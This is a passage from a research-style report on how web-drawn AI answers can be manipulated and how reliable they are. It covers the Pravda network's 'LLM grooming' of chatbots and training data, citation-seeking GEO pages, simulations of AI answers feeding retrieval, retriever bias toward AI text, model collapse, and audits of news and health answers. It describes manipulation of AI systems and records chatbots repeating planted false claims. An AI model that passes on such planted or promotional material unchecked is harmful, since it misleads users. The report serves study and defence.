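Propaganda might seem an easier case, because at least one propagandist has openly talked about influencing AI. The Pravda network is a group of 150 to 200 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in many languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines*, a firm in Crimea runs the network, which attracts almost no genuine readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

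A month later, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, seemed to confirm the warning. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, it quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan has also boasted of infecting about 35% of the world's AI (UTS, 2025, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney), but propagandists, like GEO vendors, have reasons to exaggerate their influence.

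Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test in April 2025 and reached a very different figure.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

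The chatbots linked to the network's pages at fairly similar rates in the two studies, but the rates at which they repeated false claims differed much more. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how the chatbots used the pages they found.

The wording of the questions is probably one reason. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", which assumes something that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, yes or no. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested a wider range of chatbots, including less popular ones such as Inflection's Pi.

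The lower figure also has weaknesses. Alyukov and colleagues asked each chatbot the same 13 questions eight times, so their 416 answers provide much less independent evidence than answers to 416 different questions would. Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues base their main argument on which questions produced links to Pravda sites. The three questions about widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. All 34 links came from NewsGuard's questions or from very specific ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They conclude that the chatbots cited the network because of data voids, meaning that hardly anyone else had written about these claims. They argue that successful grooming would have affected the broad questions as well.

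This is good evidence that the network has little influence on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence about intent, because a publisher that deliberately floods the web with millions of articles a year will be the first to fill many data voids without looking for them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. That counts against careful targeting, but the network could flood the web deliberately without it.

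Neither test can show whether the network has changed the models themselves, because chatbots can find its pages through live search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, which many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny fraction of an archive that adds roughly two billion items with each crawl, and developers filter the material before training.

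DFRLab also gave a large Meta model the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Most of Pravda's articles are too recent for that model to have seen, so Pravda's effect on training is unknown. DFRLab attributes Pravda's presence in the archive partly to a site map that helps crawlers find its pages, but ordinary news sites publish such maps too.

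Later audits have mostly found lower failure rates. In March 2025, the chatbots NewsGuard tested either repeated a Pravda claim or gave no answer 52% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a combined figure of 24% for May. The drop may be partly due to a change in the claims tested.

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions assumed the false claim was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did,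 and Bing's summaries did worst. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

The British think tank Demos got less encouraging results in a test also published in July 2026. It tested five language models on 50 claims from a fake human-rights organisation under EU sanctions, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. The models rejected the claims in 52% of answers and treated them as credible in 16.6%, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. In another 30.9%, they discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source. Some of the models were old or small, and OpenAI said that the one it supplied had since been retired and was never the public version of ChatGPT.

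The choice of claims may explain part of the difference between the two tests. All of NPR's narratives had spread widely, and NewsGuard had written fact-checks of them, whereas Demos took its claims from ten articles by a single outlet. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

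## Do AI answers and AI-written pages feed on each other?

AI answers can change the web that later answers draw on. People may publish copies of an answer, which an engine then retrieves as sources for new answers. Developers may train the next model on those copies. Sites that lose readers to AI answers may stop publishing. So far, researchers have shown the retrieval loop only in simulations. Training on AI text can damage a model, but keeping older human-written data in the training set largely prevents the worst damage. The evidence on lost readers comes from real websites, though it doesn't show how much the supply of pages has changed.

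### Copies of answers as sources

Suppose ChatGPT recommends five office chairs and a blogger turns the answer into an article. If ChatGPT later retrieves that article, its earlier picks will appear to be the blogger's recommendations.

In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues ran an early simulation of this process, using 200 factual questions from each of four test sets. Five language models answered the questions, and the researchers added the answers to a collection of human-written texts. The models then answered again using what a search of the enlarged collection returned, and this continued for ten rounds.

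By the end, human-written texts held less than 10% of the top 50 search results. The number of added texts makes this less striking, since five models that each add one text per question per round produce 50 texts in ten rounds, enough to fill every place.

The models' average accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds, but that average hid a more worrying change in the search results. When a model got a question wrong in the early rounds, the top five results often still contained the right answer. By the tenth round they almost never did, because AI-written texts had pushed down the human-written ones that could have corrected the mistake.

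Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, also found stable accuracy, using newer models. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten pages from Google and gradually added 20 articles that GPT-5 nano had written from random combinations of those pages. The AI articles ended up as 67% of the collection and about 80% of the top ten results, while accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. The articles were correct more often than the Google pages (67% against 52%). But because they were rewrites of the same ten pages, citing more of them adds no new evidence.

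In a second test, the added articles contained deliberate errors. They took 19% of the top ten places under a keyword search but less than 0.1% when a language model ranked the pages. Yu and colleagues credit the language model with detecting low-quality pages. The articles may also have matched the questions less well, because GPT-5 nano wrote them without seeing the Google pages.

**When a model reads its own answers.** *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tested what happens when a model's answers become new pages for it to read. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, a marketing firm with its own tool for tracking prompts. They collected 1,019 questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for them. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles,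 which joined or replaced the original pages.

Druck and Smith counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items. They counted any other question as collapsed when the two answers in every pair they sampled were paraphrases of each other. By this definition, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, where the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, the share of collapsed list questions rose from 7% to 74% in the largest test. Without self-written articles, the answers didn't collapse.

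The outcome depended partly on chance. Each of the nine runs of the Twitch question ended with a different set of streamers. When the question was about the best video games, all ten of the first answers named *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did. An item that every answer names at the end may be there only because of chance in the early rounds.

The models also cited 38.9% of the articles written from their own answers, compared with 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. One reason is that a self-written article answers the exact question. But even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited 38.2% of self-written articles and 13.3% of the original pages. Druck and Smith can't tell whether this gap arises because the articles match the model's style or because they match its conclusions. Consistent with this, Nachimovsky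 and colleagues found that a language model that edits pages to raise their rank has less success when the ranking system uses a different language model.

Ordinary AI-written pages seem to be much less of a problem. For one set of list questions, a detector classed about 40% of the original pages as AI-written, yet only 3% of the questions had collapsed at the start. That share rose to 23% after one self-written article replaced one original page.

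These simulations probably exaggerate the risk. In the search version, the collection gained nearly 30 articles on the same question, all written by the same model, and no new human-written pages. Live answers are also still far from uniform, since the brands they name vary considerably even between runs on the same day. The closest real counterpart to the simulated articles is the GEO industry's mass-produced pages, but those promote a client, so they don't simply copy the engine's answer.

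### Do search systems prefer AI-written text?

A retrieval loop would be stronger if search systems ranked AI-written text higher for reasons unrelated to its content. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023) found that many do. Dai, Zhou and colleagues had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite every passage in a collection without changing its meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Human judges compared samples of the pairs and found the two versions equally relevant to the query in almost every case.

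Search systems that compare embeddings nevertheless favoured the AI rewrites. On a collection of scientific abstracts, one system put the rewritten version of a correct passage first for 31.7% of queries and the human version first for 20.0%. Models that re-sort the first results often favoured the rewrites even more. Keyword search mostly favoured the human versions slightly, though *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) describes its preferences as varying.

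Dai and colleagues suggested that AI text suits these systems because it is more predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a high probability to each successive word. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed this explanation further in *Perplexity Trap*.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, challenged both the explanation and the idea that embedding search is inherently biased. They noticed that all the systems in the original study had extra training on MS MARCO, a large public set of queries with passages marked as relevant, so they tested several systems before and after different kinds of training. The table gives their results for one system, Contriever, on questions with answers in Wikipedia.

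| Extra training | Human version of the correct passage ranked first | AI version ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Similar questions, human-written passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Similar questions, AI-rewritten passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same system can therefore score either kind of text higher, depending on its training. Xion and Nejdl measured each passage's perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text was to the search system itself. The more predictable passage scored higher only about half the time, so perplexity explained little.

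The last row of the table suggests another feedback loop. If developers train search systems on a web that contains more and more AI text, those systems may come to favour AI text, which would then be read and copied more often.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrieval systems on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight had mixed preferences. Huang, Bi and colleagues trace the bias to the labels. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest, and so does AI text. A system trained on such labels can learn to treat fluency as a sign of relevance.

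However, fluency can explain only a small part of the bias, because its link to ranking scores was very weak, with correlations of about −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score. Huang, Bi and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing the training examples and, separately, by removing the part of the embedding that reflected these surface features.

Language models may have the opposite preference when a source's authorship is labelled. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can favour pages labelled as human-written when citing sources for their answers. Web pages rarely carry such a label, and a publisher could add a false one.

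None of these tests used ChatGPT's or Google's live ranking, so the size of any bias there is unknown. Nachimovsky and colleagues point out that such a bias would give publishers a reason to have a language model rewrite pages that were already good.

### Training on AI-written text

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. Druck and Smith report that Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained this way give less varied responses and eventually produce text that no longer resembles the original data.

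Druck and Smith illustrate the cause with a die. Suppose a statistician rolls a fair die ten times and makes a new die whose probabilities match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die can never show a 2. Ten rolls miss at least one number 73% of the time. If the statistician keeps rolling the latest die and making another from the results, more numbers disappear and none can return, until the die always shows the same number.

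Rare things usually disappear first. If 1% of chair recommendations on the web name ErgoChair, a random sample of 100 recommendations has a 37% chance of leaving it out. The sample would almost never miss a famous brand that accounts for 30% of recommendations. Real training sets are far larger, so the losses per round would be much smaller.

The result is very different if the statistician keeps the old rolls. Suppose the ten real rolls stay on record and each new die adds ten more. In round j, the new rolls are only 1/j of the record. Their random error therefore moves the estimated probabilities only 1/j as far, and adds at most 1/j² as much variance as the first ten rolls did. However many rounds follow, the total variance can't exceed the variance from the first round multiplied by

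1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named after this sum, finds that statistical models more generally can avoid collapse in a similar way. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from experiments, arguing that accumulating real and synthetic data avoids collapse. Earlier researchers had argued that keeping real data only delays it.

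*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It argues that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that collapse can be worse in larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse, as the title of *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) suggests. The die example is consistent with both sides' claims. When the old rolls remain on record, the statistician's error stays below a fixed limit even as the share of real rolls falls towards zero, so in that sense there is no collapse. But the error doesn't shrink to zero, as it would if the statistician rolled the real die every time.

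Accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it does for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others can still collapse severely. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), which fairly represents the present view, reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

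AI text is mostly adding to the human-written text on the web rather than replacing it. Most web pages still contain no detectable AI text. Developers also filter their training data and can still use archives from before ChatGPT. Complete model collapse therefore looks unlikely, but a gradual loss of rare facts and little-known names would be harder to notice.

Publishers choose which AI text to post, whereas these theories mostly assume that synthetic data enter the training set unselected. Choosing by accuracy could improve the data, but choosing by what engines cite will add more of whatever wins citations. Keeping old data also can't supply information that was never in it. Old pages can't show how a chair launched next year will wear, so somebody will have to use the chair and publish the result.

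### Who still gains from publishing?

Answer engines may reduce the number of people who find that worthwhile. Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of 68,879 Google searches, in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. The gap overstates the loss of clicks, because people who see a summary can still click the ordinary results below it. Searches that produce a summary may also need fewer clicks anyway.

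But visits from AI answers can be valuable to a seller. Tian and colleagues cite another analysis in which these visitors were 23 times as likely as visitors from ordinary search to convert, for example by buying something. If both figures are right, 1,000 searches bring 150 visits without an AI summary and 10 visits through its citations. A newspaper that earns the same amount from each visit loses 93% of its income from those searches. A shop whose visitors are 23 times as likely to buy gets the equivalent of 230 ordinary visits, more than the 150 it would get without the summary. The figures come from different analyses, and the conversion rate may be exceptional, but the newspaper would still lose more than the shop if the rate were much lower.

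Suppose an independent reviewer spends $3,000 on testing ten chairs and earns 10 cents per visit. The review pays for itself after 30,000 visits. If AI answers cut its visits from 40,000 to 20,000, it loses $1,000, and the reviewer has no financial reason to test next year's models. ErgoChair can publish its own list of the best chairs for $100. If it makes $50 on each chair, two extra sales cover the cost, even if the buyers never visited the list. The AI search engine may soon have fewer independent reviews to compare with ErgoChair's list, even though it has done nothing to favour that list.

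Publishers can also forbid AI companies to crawl their pages. *Synthetic Sources?* cites a 2025 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao in which reputable news sites were more likely to do this than sites that publish misinformation. A likely reason is that newspapers have reporting to protect and perhaps to sell, while propagandists and advertisers want their material distributed as widely as possible.

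Blocking already keeps some major publishers out of Gemini's citations. It can also lower the share of available pages that are reliable, even if no page changes. Suppose 60 of 100 pages about a news event are reliable. If half of the reliable pages and a tenth of the others become unavailable, 30 reliable pages and 36 others remain, so the reliable share falls from 60% to about 45%.

Some good sources that AI search engines often cite depend much less on clicks. Government agencies publish as part of their job, and Wikipedia's volunteers don't earn advertising income. But these sources are less useful for questions about a new office chair or a local council meeting, where somebody has to pay for first-hand testing or reporting. Wikipedia's editors also rely heavily on news reports.

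The click data measure lost visits, not how many reviewers have stopped testing or how many newspapers have cut their reporting. Such cutbacks could also have other causes, such as a weak advertising market. But if independent testing does become rarer, data voids about new products will last longer, and the seller's own pages may remain the only ones about some products.

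## How far can answers drawn from the web be relied on?

Suppose Alice asks an answer engine how much weight an ErgoChair can hold. A laboratory has measured 110 kg, but ErgoChair's website lists 150 kg. The engine could fail her in three ways:

- **A wrong answer.** It reads the laboratory's report but tells Alice 170 kg.
- **An unsupported answer.** It tells Alice 110 kg, which is right, but links to a page that doesn't mention weight.
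- **A faithful summary of a bad page.** It tells Alice 150 kg and links to ErgoChair's website, which does list 150 kg.

Goodhart's law directly explains only one of these failures, the faithful summary of a bad page. It happens when a publisher writes a page to win citations and the engine repeats the page's claims without checking them. Wrong and unsupported answers are mistakes by the language model, and they would occur even if nobody tried to influence it. Most audits measure these mistakes, but a model that made neither could still give Alice the wrong weight by accurately summarizing a bad page.

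### News answers

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the others. Without Gemini, sourcing problems would have affected about 18% of answers overall.

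The graders worked for organisations that are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their material, which may have made them strict. Each assistant was also told to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, so the study mostly measured how models handle good sources and provides little evidence about pages written to attract citations.

But even a good publisher's material can mislead. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news. Its link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the quoted material.

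The BBC had run an earlier round alone, and the share of its own answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures, which come from tests of models now more than a year old.

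More recent tests of news and civic questions had mixed results. Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers to the 22 questions analysed were accurate, and that no model repeated the core misinformation on sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, or gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The study's headline failure rate of 90% also counts bias and poor choice of sources, which are harder to judge.

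### Google's AI Overviews

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to test AI Overviews. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the test. Oumi took the questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It used one AI model to judge whether each overview answered correctly, and another to judge whether the cited sources supported every claim in the overview.

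In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but 39% were both correct and fully supported. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the sources did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% in an earlier round. Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds, and the answers became more accurate but harder to check.

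The test may exaggerate how often the overviews' links fail to support them. Oumi compared each overview only with the extracts that Google's links pointed to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could count as unsupported. Google also objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same on a corrected version of the questions, which answers the complaint about errors but doesn't show that the questions resemble real searches.

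Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used searches that were trending on Google. They ran 55,393 of them between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and 7,583 produced an overview. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. It found 11.0% unsupported:

- For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point.
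- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, although its sources explained that the craft would only loop around it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Xu and colleagues didn't read the social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

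Health answers did much worse in a later audit. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, give or take about 12 percentage points. The doctors had named inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. In emergencies, however, 94.9% of the overviews told the user to seek care with appropriate urgency.

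| Audit | Material | Accuracy | Lack of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 2,709 news answers from four assistants | Significant problems in 20% of answers | Significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers |
| Oumi | AI Overviews for difficult factual questions | About 9% of answers wrong | 33% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches | Not measured | 11% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews for health questions | A claim doctors had warned against in 22% of the overviews where they had named one | 43% of checkable cited statements |

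The figures in the last column range from 11% to 43% partly because the audits used different tests. Xu and colleagues compared a claim with every page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues compared it only with the pages cited for that claim. The health questions were also longer and more complicated than ordinary searches. The range is therefore not evidence that AI Overviews got four times worse between April and September.

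Agnoli and colleagues also found that accuracy had no relationship to citation support. Overviews with no citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%). This may be because Gemini answers largely from what it learned in training and finds links afterwards. If so, a page written to attract citations might change the links in an answer about a familiar topic without changing the advice. It would have more influence on answers about a new product that isn't in the model's training data.

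### Faithful summaries of bad pages

An AI overview can get a perfect score for citation support even if every page it cites is an advertisement. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of how accurately overviews reported them, so fixing one problem wouldn't fix the other.

The best comparison of how overviews treat dubious material comes from researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre, who collected a week of Google results on two conspiracy theories in January 2026. One is that aircraft trails, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea about keeping shops and services close to homes, are a plot to control residents. The team searched for each topic in neutral words and in words a believer might use, such as "15 minute city segregation".

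Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam report in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that the overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory. 12.5% of the overviews on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Ordinary search results for believers' searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

The two topics may differ because Google demoted chemtrails pages after researchers criticised its results in 2015, whereas the theory about 15-minute cities is newer. Google told The Conversation, the website that first published the researchers' article, that overviews, like ordinary search, aim to match web content to the words of the query. A query phrased as a believer would phrase it can therefore lead to pages written by believers. Probably few of those pages were written for AI systems, so this is evidence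 that overviews can pass on bad material, but not that anyone is gaming them.

Similarly, in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been fewer reliable pages about those stories. A Stanford study offers some evidence that sources matter. Leading models were poor at fact-checking even with web search, and giving them carefully selected evidence helped more than using a more capable model (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*).

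### When do three sources count as one?

An answer with three links may be no better supported than an answer with one, because all three pages may have taken their information from the same source.

Suppose Alice reads that ErgoChair's new chair will last ten years. Before seeing any sources, she thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each source is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent source multiplies the odds by four. Three independent sources give

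(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

or a probability of 88%. If two of the pages copied the third, they add nothing, because they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. The odds are then only 4/9, a probability of 31%.

Alice usually can't tell whether a page is a copy. Suppose an independent page would make the claim 40% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If there is a chance c that a further page merely copied the first, that page multiplies the odds by

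(c + 0.4(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

| Chance that each of the other two pages is a copy | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 100% | 31% |

Even a small chance of copying removes much of the value of agreement between sources. Twenty newspapers that reprint one careful news agency report are together as reliable as the agency on that point, but no more reliable.

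The same formula covers paid promotion if c is the chance that ErgoChair paid for the page, since a paid page will praise the chair whether or not the praise is true. Three pages that each have an independent 50% chance of being paid for raise Alice's estimate from 10% to only 19%. If ErgoChair certainly paid for all three, her estimate stays at 10%. In Bayesian terms, Goodhart's law means that as more publishers make a claim because it wins citations, finding that claim on a page becomes weaker evidence that it is true.

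Language models don't reliably make this correction. In one earlier experiment, all 13 models switched to a false claim when the same account repeated it. But models can sometimes trace a claim to its origin. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a Taiwanese petition against the president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a similar test, Meta AI wrongly attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites had spread it.

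Even when the citations are honest, it can be impossible to trace a claim back to whoever first made it. In the Musk example, Gemini attributed a claim to Wikipedia, whose page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

### Which questions are most exposed?

The calculation suggests that answers to a question are vulnerable to manipulation when there are few independent sources and someone gains from a particular answer. The ratings here are rough judgements based on these two conditions.

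| Question | Independent sources | Who gains from shaping the answer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a newly invented term mean? | Often none | Whoever invented it | High |
| Is this niche product any good? | Few, if anyone has tested it | The seller | High |
| What has just happened? | Few at first, with many copies | Propagandists and attention-seekers | High, then falling |
| What is the best office chair? | Some, among many sellers' pages | Every seller | High for getting onto the list |
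| What are the arguments about a well-known policy? | Many | Campaigners | Moderate |
| How many countries are hosting the World Cup? | Very many | Almost nobody | Low |

The experiments with planted pages support the ratings for new terms, where no other pages competed with the invented claims. Audits of news answers suggest that fast-moving subjects are harder in general. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of World Cup hosts. The death toll kept changing, so these problems could arise without anyone manipulating the reports.

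Chatbots' accuracy on recent news also depends on the region the news comes from and how the question is worded. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions based on that day's reports from six regional BBC services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that accuracy differed substantially between regions and fell sharply when a question was imperfect.

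When reliable pages don't exist yet, a chatbot's safest response may be to decline to answer, but chatbots now do this much less often. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that in NewsGuard's audits, refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the share of answers spreading a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. If the refusal and false-claim rates are both shares of all questions, chatbots spread false claims in about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024, so nearly half of the increase came from answering questions they would once have refused. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals also made the chatbots more useful for some questions.

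Established facts are the least exposed to manipulation. NPR reports that researchers found models may also do much better on false claims once fact-checking articles about those claims enter their training data. But models can still get facts wrong when there is little reason to manipulate them. AI Overviews got about 9% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, although hardly anybody would profit from falsifying most of the facts tested.

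### What do readers see and check?

Readers seldom open the sources. In the Pew data on Google searches, people clicked a source cited in the AI summary on 1% of their visits to results pages with a summary. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, found one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of visits and the second a share of users, and someone who opens a link once a month could truthfully say they click through.

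Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by 33%. Users reported no greater satisfaction. Fewer clicks mean that few people would notice an unsupported answer, but they don't prove that people were misled, because many searches need only a short answer.

Trust is still fairly high. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, as do almost half of those under 35. Experience may be making some users more cautious. Stanford HAI reports that about half of the American adults who get news from chatbots have seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third have had difficulty telling what was true.

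Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people trust an AI answer more when it includes citations. Yet in their own health audit, answers with citations were no more accurate than those without.

Opening a citation is most useful for finding answers that the cited page doesn't support. If Alice follows the link for 110 kg and finds no mention of weight, she knows there is a problem. But if the engine has accurately summarised ErgoChair's website, she finds 150 kg there and may become more confident in a false figure. To catch this error, she needs a source that doesn't depend on ErgoChair, such as the laboratory's report.

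A warning inside an answer helps only if the reader reaches it. Meta AI's answer about the story of Ukrainian soldiers included a warning that no official confirmation had been found, but not until the sixth paragraph.

### Do answer engines filter better than a hurried reader?

It is fairer to compare answer engines with ordinary readers than with an ideal researcher, because few people investigate the origin of every claim. A hurried reader may open one or two links and believe them, while an engine can read dozens of pages in several languages and sometimes explains why a source is unreliable. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English.

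NPR's test is the best evidence for this view, since chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The test was lenient towards search, because a results page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the story, even if a hurried reader would never have opened it. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate of search on stories that favoured Russia. NPR compared answers with links and didn't test what people believed after reading either.

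Sites cited in AI Overviews are more credible on average than those on the first page of results, but a reader who opens only the top links gains little or nothing in source quality from the overview. Xu and colleagues scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page links. Social media and similar platforms made up 14% of the overviews' citations but half of the first-page links. When Xu and colleagues compared the overviews with only the top three links for the same searches, the links scored slightly higher (0.75 against 0.74). Agnoli and colleagues likewise found that the top five health results were slightly better than the overviews' sources on four of six quality measures.

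These comparisons also provide little evidence about shopping, where the incentive to do GEO is probably strongest. NPR tested state propaganda, and only 23 of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected came from shopping searches. Their credibility scores mostly apply to whole websites, so a paid chair review in a respected magazine would get the magazine's score.

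## What can search companies, platforms and regulators do?

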